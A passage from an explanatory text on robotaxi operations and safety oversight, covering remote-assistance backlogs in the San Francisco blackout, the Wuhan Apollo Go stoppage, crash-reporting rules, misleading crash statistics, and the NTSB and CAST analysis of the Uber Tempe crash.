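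The delays also affected emergency services. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that stopped Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. According to The Voice of San Francisco, the mayor had to contact the company's executives directly. Tow-truck companies also had a backlog. One operator quoted in Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human Assistance* said that finding a stuck Waymo could take from ten minutes to an hour because the company does not share the car's exact location.

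Waymo told the city's supervisors that it had not cancelled trips immediately because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations. It had also relied on PG&E's estimates of when power would return, which proved too optimistic. Meanwhile, the city was asking residents to stay at home and wanted the streets clear. Woods would call this working at cross-purposes, since each side pursued a sensible local goal, but Waymo's goal interfered with the city's.

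### What Waymo disclosed

Waymo reported in its filing that 829 of its cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and that there were 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, so some cars stopped more than once. SFCTA's figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis appears to count stops rather than cars. Not all of the stops were at dark signals. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of all the stops, and crews had to retrieve the car after the rest, which fits SFCTA's figure of at least 63 manual retrievals. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders moved a car, but the city's emergency management director said there were many.

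Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo's representative declined to give the commission a count or a timeline in early January, and the company filed these numbers three weeks later. At a hearing of the city's supervisors on 2 March, Waymo apologised but declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, how many assistants it had per car, or when it would have more capacity. Its incident response manager could not say how many extra staff it had hired for surges, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

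Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. This ratio is hard to interpret without the number of requests and the time each one takes. Waymo treats the number of requests as a trade secret, and *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that all seven companies Markey questioned refused to disclose how often assistants step in.

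Outside experts had to guess at the cause. Koopman told Fortune that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault, and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had trouble. His point about suspending service is reasonable, but he understates the software's role, because its confirmation rule produced the surge. Smith considered three explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*: the wireless links had failed, the cars had rejected the assistants' advice, or Waymo had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. Mobile networks did fail in the blackout, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo's account mentions only the backlog, which could have resulted from poor sorting or too few staff.

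Smith also thinks a car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not is arguably level 3, not level 4, on the industry's scale. A level 4 system needs no human to take over, and it should keep moving safely or reach a minimal risk condition while it waits for advice.

### A queue with invented numbers

In this example with invented figures, each of a fleet's 1,000 cars meets a dark signal every 5 minutes, so the fleet makes 200 crossings a minute. The software requests confirmation at 10% of them, and an assistant needs 30 seconds to answer each request.

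Requests per minute = 200 × 0.10 = 20

Assistants needed = 20 × 0.5 minutes = 10

Ten assistants are the bare minimum, because requests come in clumps and assistants cannot work ahead during quiet minutes. Eight assistants can answer only 16 requests a minute, so the backlog at first grows by 4 a minute, and nearly 40 cars are waiting after ten minutes. The growth then slows because waiting cars do not reach any more signals. It stops when 200 cars are waiting at junctions, each for about 12 minutes, and the 800 still moving send 16 requests a minute, which matches the team's capacity.

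A shortage of two assistants has thus immobilised a fifth of the fleet, and the stationary cars make the junctions harder to read. If the share of crossings that need confirmation rises from 10% to 15%, the eight assistants can keep only 533 cars moving, and the other 467 wait nearly half an hour each. This 50% rise in demand per crossing would more than double the number of stranded cars, the kind of sudden collapse that Woods calls brittleness.

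The real numbers must have differed from those in the example. Seventy assistants taking 30 seconds per answer could clear 140 requests a minute, seven times the surge in the example. If Waymo had about that many on duty in December, there were far more requests, answers took much longer, or few assistants were available. Assistants also serve other cities, and Waymo assigns a request only to someone certified for that type.

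### Comparing the remedies

Extra staff can help clear the backlog, but they have to start early. In the example, if four extra assistants log in after half an hour, about 90 cars are already waiting, and the enlarged team needs nearly 20 minutes to clear them. In San Francisco, the first signals went dark about five hours before the surge. Waymo has since set up an alert that goes off when requests about dark signals rise suddenly. An alert based on the number of dark signals the cars were crossing would probably have gone off much sooner. Reserve staff who rarely do the job and have to work fast may approve something they should not. Even regular assistants sometimes give a wrong answer, as one did about the school bus.

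Reducing the number of requests helps more, because the benefit grows with the fleet. If the software requests confirmation at 5% of crossings instead of 10%, five assistants can keep up. Waymo has chosen this approach. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more context so that they send fewer requests. But the cars then cross some junctions without confirmation where they would previously have asked. If the example fleet requested no confirmations, it would make 20 such crossings a minute. If an assistant would have stopped one in 10,000 of them, a car would wrongly enter a junction about once every eight hours; at one in 100, it would happen every five minutes.

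Waymo could calculate the true figure from its records of how often assistants told a car to wait, but it has not published one. Outsiders cannot derive it from the 7,000 crossings because the company did not say how many of them an assistant had confirmed. The region marker also creates a risk. If staff draw the boundary too wide or leave it in place after the power returns, every car inside it works from the same wrong information.

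Triage doesn't reduce the total amount of work, but it can prevent the worst harm. A car blocking an ambulance should be freed before one at an empty junction. Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which cars are released also matters. A system that treats each car as independent will not find the right order. Waymo told the supervisors that it had created a form of triage. Cars at the bottom of the list may wait a very long time, possibly with passengers inside, and a dispatcher who cannot see the ambulance may rank the car in front of it last.

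Koopman recommends withdrawing cars early, and the arithmetic supports this. In the example, eight assistants can handle 800 cars, so the operator only has to take 200 off the road to stop the queue from forming. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, wrote to Markey that it monitors its assistants' workload in real time and will reduce the number of available taxis if necessary. This is close to using Woods's risk of saturation to decide how many cars to run. Withdrawal also has drawbacks. People lose a means of transport when they may need it badly, and cars on their way to a depot have to cross dark signals too. The depot may also be without power. Waymo had begun recalling cars at about 3 p.m. because of outages at its own facilities.

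The city can help by telling the operator which streets to avoid. San Francisco's fire and emergency departments want their warnings to go directly into Waymo's software, but the company would not commit to this at the hearing. With a direct feed, dispatchers would not have to phone in each incident, but one mistaken or forged message could divert the whole fleet. The feed also would not help with cars already inside the area, so responders would still need a person to answer the phone. A California law passed in 2024 gave operators until 1 July 2026 to provide a line that connects responders within 30 seconds.

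Of these measures, early withdrawal seems the best protection against an unforeseen surge in requests, because it works whatever the requests are about. Requiring fewer confirmations would have helped more on 20 December, but it only helps when traffic lights are dark, and the next surge may come from smoke or flooded streets.

### When the whole fleet stops at once

Extra assistants cannot help if the cars cannot reach them or act on their advice. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped on the roads of Wuhan. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m. and later attributed the stoppage to a suspected system failure, according to Caixin Global (2026). *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (The Next Web, 2026) describes some cars standing in the middle lanes of ring roads with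 traffic passing on both sides. Passengers were stuck for up to two hours, Gioino (2026) reported, and one told a journalist that it took her 30 minutes to reach customer support. The police reported no injuries, although *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of cars that other vehicles had hit from behind.

Baidu had over 1,000 cars in the city, according to ForkLog (2026), so perhaps a tenth of them stopped. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026) reported that by late April the company had still not commented on the cause and China had suspended new permits for autonomous vehicles. It is therefore unclear whether the cars lost contact with a server, received a faulty command or shared some other fault. A queue of requests may have lengthened the wait, but nothing so far suggests that it started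 the stoppage.

An earthquake could fill the streets with confusing scenes and disable the mobile network at the same time. Waymo says its cars can find a place to pull over by themselves if they lose contact with remote assistants. After an earthquake, that ability would matter more than the size of the remote team, and several hundred cars would have to use it at once on damaged streets.

Koopman argues that, after the blackout, regulators should require Waymo to prove it can handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, an autonomy researcher at George Mason University and former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wants federal rules that guarantee backup remote operations during a catastrophic failure. Both told Reuters that operators should need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size (*Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*,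 Insurance Journal). Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's current rulemaking, because the company had already identified improvements.

The case for tying permits to fleet size is stronger, because doubling the number of cars doubles the requests they send in a blackout but adds no room on the streets. Cummings's backup centres would not help if the radio links were down, so a permit should also require a drill in which the operator cuts the links to a large group of cars and regulators count how many clear the road.

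## Detecting and reporting failures

Most failures are less obvious than the stopped robotaxis in San Francisco and Wuhan. In the earlier example, a taxi drives over a fire hose and hurts nobody. A human driver would feel the bump and might mention it to someone, but the operator of a driverless taxi finds out only if a sensor detects it, a person reports it or a later search finds it.

### How a failure comes to be known

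Driverless cars record more data than they can send or keep, so their software uses triggers to mark the moments worth saving, such as an impact, hard braking or a request for help. Triggers work at all hours and in every car, but they catch only the signals that engineers thought to include, and some depend on the same perception software that made the mistake. If the software mistakes a hose on the road for a painted line and the car drives over it, the only trace may be a jolt like one from a pothole.

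Once engineers know about one hose, they can search the stored logs for others the fleet has encountered. The search fails if nobody thinks to look or if the recording is gone. The modified testing rules that the California DMV (2026) issued in January require companies to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision and keep it for three years. A recorder that saved only this minimum would have captured none of the Cruise dragging, which happened after the impact.

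Remote assistants notice scenes that confuse the cars and clusters of requests from one street, but a car that misreads a scene with high confidence doesn't send a request. Riders notice harsh braking or a car running a red light, but they can't report what happens when a car is empty. The Cruise car was empty, as was the Waymo that drove into floodwater in San Antonio in April 2026.

Police and fire crews notice traffic violations and obstruction. In July 2026 NHTSA warned developers of "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). Some cars had driven into emergency scenes or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. But officers see only what happens in front of them, and for years they had no good way to record it. In 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo after an illegal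 U-turn but could not write a ticket because there was no driver, according to Jacobs's *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*.

Other people's cameras can record failures that the car's own software misses. School-bus cameras have recorded robotaxis illegally passing stopped buses. In May 2026, online videos showed two Waymos stopped in floodwater in Atlanta. Waymo had believed it could fix its software without interrupting service, but it then suspended service in six cities, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*. Such footage shows only the outside of the car, and only where somebody happens to be filming. Journalists can connect incidents that a company handles separately and publish failures that nobody is required to report. But they prefer dramatic failures and rarely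 know how many trips went well.

How much the public learns also depends on the city. Austin's online dashboard listed 31 incidents for 2026 by mid-May, while Dallas had nothing similar, so comparing the two cities would mostly show differences in record-keeping.

### What companies must report in the United States

The main federal reporting requirement is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025. It requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes on public roads involving ADSs or Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human watches the road. A crash counts if the system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand, so a company can't avoid reporting on the grounds that the software handed back control just before impact.

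Companies have five days to report a crash in which someone died or went to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The same deadline applies to an ADS crash if any vehicle needs a tow. Reports of less serious ADS crashes are due by the 15th of the following month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, the company must still report the crash if its vehicle was the only one involved or struck something. The exemption therefore mainly covers minor crashes in which another driver hits the robotaxi.

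The deadline for reporting a crash runs from the day the company receives notice of it, even if the notice comes from a lawsuit or a news story and the company hasn't verified it. Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

Before the 2025 amendment, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026) argues that this kept company staff on call on weekends, although the agency often did not follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after noteworthy crashes. The longer deadline probably does little harm. Even under the one-day rule, Cruise's first report in 2023 arrived on time but left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

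President Trump's transition team recommended repealing the crash-reporting order, according to Engadget's *Trump's team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*, but NHTSA narrowed it instead. The order runs until April 2028, and in May 2026 the agency applied for a three-year extension of the approval it needs to collect the reports. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), a November survey of the agency's actions, mentions no change to the order. Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that in June NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary safety and transparency programme. A month later the transportation secretary asked Congress for mandatory safety management systems and national data-sharing.

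The order covers only crashes, which is its largest gap. The long stops in the San Francisco blackout would not have required a report unless there was a collision, and neither would driving over a hose without damaging it. NHTSA can investigate other failures, but it has to learn of them some other way.

California has filled part of this gap. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules, adopted on 28 April, that add mileage, system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking to what companies report. The duties vary with the type of permit. A company testing driverless cars must report monthly on each car that became stuck, including how long it was stuck and how it was moved. It must also say whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle, stopped on rail tracks or was stuck near other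 cars from the same fleet. These duties start 120 days after the rules took effect, around the end of August 2026.

The new reports might still miss most of the stops in a blackout like San Francisco's, because the form records the time until a human driver, on the scene or remote, moved the car, and the cars in San Francisco drove on by themselves after nearly all of their stops. The hard-braking rule applies when a car loses at least 3 metres per second of speed while braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, but only on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that a broader rule would count good reactions as faults. That concern is fair, but the 35 mph threshold excludes many of the streets where robotaxis meet pedestrians.

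Since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as a priority. The state will also keep the June 2025 terms of NHTSA's crash-reporting order if the agency rescinds it.

### Why California dropped disengagement reports

For about a decade, California's best-known data on self-driving cars came from its disengagement reports, which counted the times a safety driver took over or the software gave up control. *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, by Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, analysed the reports for 2014 to 2016. They covered 144 cars from 12 companies, which drove 1,116,605 miles with 5,328 disengagements (one every 210 miles) and 42 accidents. The reports had no standard format, and the researchers had to extract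 the text from scanned documents before comparing them.

Humans initiated 48% of the disengagements, so the count depended heavily on how cautious the safety drivers were. Taking over early made the road safer but also made the car look worse. A company could improve its figures by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over or by testing on easier streets. The measure was also of little use for judging a driverless service.

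The California DMV concluded that disengagements did not provide meaningful safety insights. Companies testing with a safety driver now report only takeovers in response to a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from driving reliably. This excludes routine and precautionary takeovers, but the company decides which takeovers those are. If the software works as designed and steers towards a cyclist, the company might argue that nothing malfunctioned.

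### Britain, the UN and the EU

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors who investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles to identify risks, not to assign blame. The act also makes it a crime for companies to withhold safety information or give false information. In 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the act fully in the second half of 2027, so the inspectors have no track record yet.

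UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, requires manufacturers to monitor their systems in service and report critical incidents to the authority that approved the vehicle. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles goes further by requiring manufacturers to report serious occurrences quickly and submit a yearly report on the system's performance. Reportable occurrences include driving outside the operating limits and failing to reach a minimal risk condition, even if there is no crash. Manufacturers must also report newly identified scenarios that matter for safety, though how well this works depends largely on whether they recognise such scenarios.

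### Lessons from aviation and medicine

Pilots, controllers and mechanics in the United States can report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes the names before it shares a report. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes. The reports include events that no instrument would detect, but because reporting is voluntary, they cannot show how often something happens.

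In a driverless fleet, remote assistants, field crews and safety drivers could use a confidential reporting scheme. An assistant who skips a camera check without consequence has learned something the company needs to know, but has good reasons to keep quiet. The federal order places duties on companies but gives that assistant no confidential way to report.

In the United States, makers of medical devices must tell the Food and Drug Administration, usually within 30 days, about a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, even if it hurt nobody the first time. Under a similar rule, a robotaxi company would have to consider what the hose incident could have led to. But the rule leaves room for judgement, and a company can persuade itself that a recurrence would be harmless.

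Carl Macrae, a professor at Nottingham University Business School, has studied how health services could learn from failures of autonomous systems. The school's *Autonomous incidents* describes the project, which ran in 2023 and 2024 with the Care Quality Commission, England's health and care regulator. It lists four obstacles: opaque technology, unfamiliar kinds of failure, the range of expertise needed, and the number of organisations that share responsibility.

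Macrae's team approached these obstacles by working through a hypothetical failure. The University of York's *Autonomous incidents* gives the example of an automated system for screening medical images that misses a diagnosis in many patients. Clinicians, regulators and developers map the events that might lead to this and work out what data each group would need. They then simulate the whole investigation and define who should be responsible for what.

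Missed diagnoses make a good scenario because nothing crashes. Each hospital may see one patient diagnosed late, which also happens with human radiologists, so the pattern appears only when someone pools the cases. The rehearsal can reveal, before any patient is harmed, that nobody is responsible for pooling them. York describes only early results, mainly possible incident types and the development of the scenario, so it is unknown whether the approach improves learning in practice. A city, its fire department and a robotaxi operator could try the same exercise with the hose scenario.

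### How crash counts mislead

NHTSA's crash data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, states that companies do not have to submit their mileage or fleet size. The crash counts therefore do not account for exposure, the amount of driving in which a crash could have occurred. The table shows how this and other problems could affect the data for a hypothetical fleet that triples its mileage just as the reporting rules change.

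| | First half-year | Second half-year |
|---|---|---|
| Reports in the public file | 20 | 36 |
| Second reports of the same crash | −4 | 0 |
| Crashes not yet in the file | 0 | +6 |
| Minor crashes exempt under the new rules | 0 | +6 |
| Crashes on a constant definition | 16 | 48 |
| Miles driven | 2 million | 6 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 8 | 8 |

Crash figures can change even when the vehicles' safety has not. A newspaper that compares the number of reports will find that crashes rose by 80%, while the company can divide the same reports by its mileage and announce that the rate fell by 40%, from 10 to 6 per million miles.

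Analysts can correct some of these errors. NHTSA gives reports of the same crash a shared identifier, although it may be wrong or missing if a company entered the vehicle's details incorrectly. Analysts can also wait for late reports to arrive. The Dallas Observer gave national ADS crash counts of 118 for January 2026, 88 for February and 31 for March. The drop more likely reflects incomplete data for March than an almost fourfold improvement in safety in two months. However, analysts cannot count the exempt crashes unless the company publishes them voluntarily.

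Different reporting thresholds also distort comparisons with human drivers. Banerjee and colleagues calculated that self-driving test cars were up to 4,000 times more likely than human drivers to have an accident. But companies had to report even minor collisions involving their test cars, while many human drivers never tell the police about a scraped bumper. The figure is therefore too high by an unknown amount.

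The reports also vary in quality. A company with good telemetry, meaning data that its cars send back automatically, learns of more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain. Tesla had reported over 1,500 crashes by December 2024, mostly with driver assistance, and Smith told Reuters that its larger fleet and better real-time data could explain the disproportionate number. First reports may also leave the injuries or road conditions unknown. Companies must send an update if they receive important new information, but they do not have to look for it.

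### Sorting failures automatically

A large fleet produces more recordings of failures than people can watch, and a fixed list of categories will not include a new kind of failure. *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) uses AI models to propose the categories instead.

Their method starts with recordings in which the moment of failure is already marked. Working outwards from that moment, the software keeps an image only if it differs enough from the last one kept. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model that can interpret images, then describes what happened and suggests a cause. A second model, o4-mini, groups these explanations several times, following differently worded instructions, and merges the results into one list. It then assigns each recording to the groups that fit and flags any recordings that fit none.

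The researchers first tried this on kitchen robots, whose failures experts had already labelled. Another AI model rated the explanations as matching the experts' in 76% of 100 simulated cases and 57% of 30 real ones. The merged list covered all eight of the experts' categories. For driving, they used 1,500 dashcam videos of crashes and near misses involving human drivers, because no failure logs from autonomous vehicles were public. The groups, such as rear-end collisions and unsafe lane changes, resembled a typology from the US Department of Transportation.

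The most convincing result came from a robot navigating simulated offices. Some groups of its failures involved thin protruding objects or featureless walls. When the researchers collected extra training examples in places with such features, the robot's failure rate fell from 46% to 18%. The same number of examples collected evenly across the building reduced it only to 34%. This test measured the robot's behavior, so it did not rely on one AI model grading another.

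The method works only on failures that somebody has already found and marked. It can also produce plausible but wrong explanations, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. A model given video of the Cruise collision might have described the pull-over correctly, but it could not have identified the car's false detection of a side impact or the map error behind it. Newer models will probably explain videos better, but they would still need the car's internal data. An engineer looking for surprises may do best to start with the recordings that fit no group.

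### Publication or confidentiality

Operators have two good arguments against full publication. A detailed account of a crash can reveal how an operator's software works, and raw counts make companies with large fleets and good telemetry look worse. According to Reuters' sources, Tesla believed that the federal data could mislead consumers.

Regulators need companies to report promptly and frankly, but must also show the public that they are acting. NHTSA treats most of the crash form as public, since similar details are available from police records. It lets companies request confidentiality for three items: the automation version, whether the vehicle was within its operating limits, and the narrative of what happened.

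The system version, the operating limits and the narrative of the crash are among the items researchers need most in a crash report. Without the version, they may be unable to tell whether a crash came before or after an update. Without the operating limits, they cannot distinguish a car that strayed outside its design conditions from one that failed within them. Without the narrative, they may know that a car hit an object but not what the object was, such as a fire hose.

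NASA's confidential reporting scheme for aviation publishes what happened but hides who reported it. NHTSA's file names the company and may leave out what happened. For crashes, the stronger case is for publishing the narrative, the system version and the mileage, redacting only real trade secrets. Publishing mileage would also correct much of the distortion that companies object to in the counts.

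The aviation model seems better for near misses and mistakes that staff report voluntarily, because they may never report them if doing so could get someone fired. It would be harder to run for robotaxis. Where a city has only one or two operators, removing the company's name from a report would rarely hide which company it was, and a manager could often work out which assistant was on shift.

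## Investigating the causes of an accident

A crash report usually establishes that something went wrong but not why. Finding the cause takes an investigation, and no operator has the resources to investigate every incident. The Energy Institute's *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026) advises operators to set clear priorities for which incidents, including near misses, to investigate.

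Investigators normally start by preserving the data and reconstructing the timeline. They then ask what information each part of the system had, look for the conditions that made the failure possible, and write recommendations. One of the best-documented investigations followed the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. A test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit her at 39 mph as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. She was the first pedestrian to die in a collision with an autonomous vehicle. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated for 20 months. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is the main source for what follows.

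### Preserving and checking the data

Investigators need the car's logs, its exact software version and map, and the staff's messages before anyone overwrites them. Uber supplied recordings of the whole 39-minute drive on public roads, but Volvo's built-in modules kept only 8 to 15 seconds. Some evidence was never collected. Uber's policy required a drug test after a crash, but nobody asked the operator, the employee in the driver's seat, to take one, even though a supervisor arrived immediately.

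Investigators also have to check sources against each other. In the dashboard video, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact, which suggests that nobody could have seen her in time. But when police repeated the scene four days later at the same hour, the officer driving the car could see an officer standing in for her from 637 feet away. The operator said she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log showed no input, and a streaming service's records showed a television show playing on her account throughout the trip.

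### The last six seconds

The car was driving itself at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane. Herzberg was crossing from the left, where there was no crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
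| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along the next lane and nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, at a distance of about 350 feet. It predicted an object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for its class, such as following a lane. But each time the software changed her classification, it discarded her past positions. It therefore never used her steady movement across the road, which would have shown where she was heading. It also could not assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who was away from a crosswalk.

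The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It defined an emergency as a need to brake harder than 7 m/s² or to increase braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then suppressed emergency action for one second, a delay Uber had added so that false alarms would not cause violent braking. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the software did not alert her. After the delay, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alarm and began a plan to slow gradually.

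The operator looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again one second before it. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking.

### The conditions behind the failure

During the trip, the operator looked down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. Uber could have discovered such habits, because every test car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the video, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, in the year before the crash they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules and fired nine of them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's video.

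Until the autumn of 2017, each of Uber's autonomous cars carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. After introducing a tablet that made recording easier, Uber gave both jobs to one person and used the freed staff to run more cars. The company had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no safety management system (a set of procedures for finding risks, controlling them and checking that the controls work). Its head of operations was also its safety manager.

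Uber had also disabled Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. The two systems' radars interfered with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but track tests by the British firm Thatcham Research supported the same conclusion.

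Arizona did not require Uber to apply for permission or submit a safety plan. NHTSA, the federal regulator, invited developers to submit voluntary safety self-assessments but did not evaluate them.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors, all resulting from an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight. All six recommendations went to organisations. The NTSB asked NHTSA to make the self-assessments mandatory and to evaluate them. It asked Arizona to require an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and to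 have experts review the application. It asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to urge other states to do the same. Finally, it asked Uber to finish setting up a safety management system.

### Who investigates

A company's own inquiry is usually the fastest, because its staff have the logs and know the software. After the Tempe crash, Uber carried out an internal review and commissioned an external one, led by a former head of the NTSB. Uber used the reviews' recommendations to change its cars and procedures, and resumed testing eleven months before the federal report appeared. But the company also decides what its inquiry covers. For example, the law firm that Cruise hired after its 2023 collision did not assess whether the cars were safe.

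A regulator's defect investigation has legal force because it can lead to a recall, but it covers only whether the product has a safety defect. Software that discards a pedestrian's past positions might count as a defect, but cutting the number of operators from two to one is harder to describe as a defect in a vehicle. A regulator would also have difficulty finding fault with its own oversight.

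An independent inquiry can cover all of this. The NTSB does not assign fault or liability, and US law bars its reports from civil suits for damages, so companies have less reason to withhold information. The NTSB could criticise NHTSA and Arizona as freely as Uber. But it is slow and cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations. It also relies on the organisations involved for technical help. Uber, Volvo and Arizona's transport department were formal parties to the investigation.

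The three kinds of inquiry are most useful together. An independent agency can take 20 months to investigate, and a fleet cannot keep running unchanged for that long. A company can produce findings sooner, but someone it does not pay needs to check them later.

### The root-cause chain

The simplest form of "find and fix" is to start from the harm and keep asking why. Herzberg died because the car hit her. It hit her because nobody braked, and nobody braked because the operator was looking at her phone, against the rules. The obvious recommendations are to dismiss the operator and enforce the phone ban.

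Another investigator could ask why the software didn't brake earlier, arrive at the discarded positions and recommend a software patch. Both chains are accurate, but neither reaches the decision to remove the second operator unless the investigator happens to ask the right further question, and the method has no rule for when to stop asking. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* calls the appeal of a single cause "root cause seduction" and warns that companies end up fixing symptoms and having the same accident again.

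More elaborate linear methods can also miss causes. A bow-tie diagram shows the causes of a hazard on one side, its consequences on the other and barriers along the lines between them. In *Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident*, Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli (2023) compared this method with the federal findings on the crash and concluded that it would have left out several of the roles and causes involved. A simple chain of causes is still a quick and adequate way to explain a failure such as a cracked brake hose.

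### STAMP and CAST

*A new accident model for engineering safer systems* (Leveson) proposed an alternative called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a control problem. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) describes the basic loop, in which a controller acts on a process and gets feedback about it. The controller uses the feedback to form a process model, which is its picture of the process's state, and chooses its next action based on that model. The controller can be software, a driver, a manager or a government agency. Accidents happen when the controllers together fail to keep the system within safe limits, often because one of them has a wrong process model.

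CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) applies this idea to an accident that has already happened. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, describes a procedure with roughly these steps:

1. Define the system, the hazard and the safety limits that someone should have enforced.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who controls what and what feedback they get.
3. List the events that led directly to the loss.
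4. Starting with the equipment and working upwards, ask of each controller what it was responsible for, what it did, what information it had and why its action made sense at the time.
5. Examine how the controllers communicated and how the system had changed before the accident.
6. Write recommendations for the whole structure.

The definition of the hazard matters. An MIT OpenCourseWare assignment tells students to describe a state of the whole system rather than the behaviour of one component. For Tempe, "the operator looks at her phone" would be too narrow. A better version is "a test car is on course to hit a person and nothing will stop it in time". From the federal findings, an analyst could fill in the fourth step like this:

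| Controller | Responsibility | Information it had | Why control failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software | Keep clear of people | Her position, many times a second | Discarded her past positions, so its model showed an object that was stationary or following a lane |
| Operator | Take over in an emergency | The view of the road, but no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact | Was watching her phone, in a job that required long, uneventful monitoring |
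| Uber's managers | Make sure operators were watching | Video that they seldom checked, and 18 known violations | Assumed attentive operators and removed the second one |
| Arizona | Protect the public during tests | No safety plan to review | Had no approval process |

The recommendations follow from the gaps in the table. Disciplining the operator would address only one of them. The software should alert the operator as soon as it detects an emergency. Managers need to learn that an operator has stopped watching within seconds of it happening, rather than after a complaint. Someone who doesn't answer to the testing team should have the power to halt testing, and the state should see a safety plan before it allows tests.

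The six federal recommendations look much more like the results of a CAST analysis than of a root-cause chain, although the statement of probable cause begins with the operator. However, CAST takes longer than root-cause analysis, and its results depend on how the analyst draws the control structure. It also produces many recommendations without ranking them, so a company with limited staff still has to decide which to carry out first.

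### FRAM

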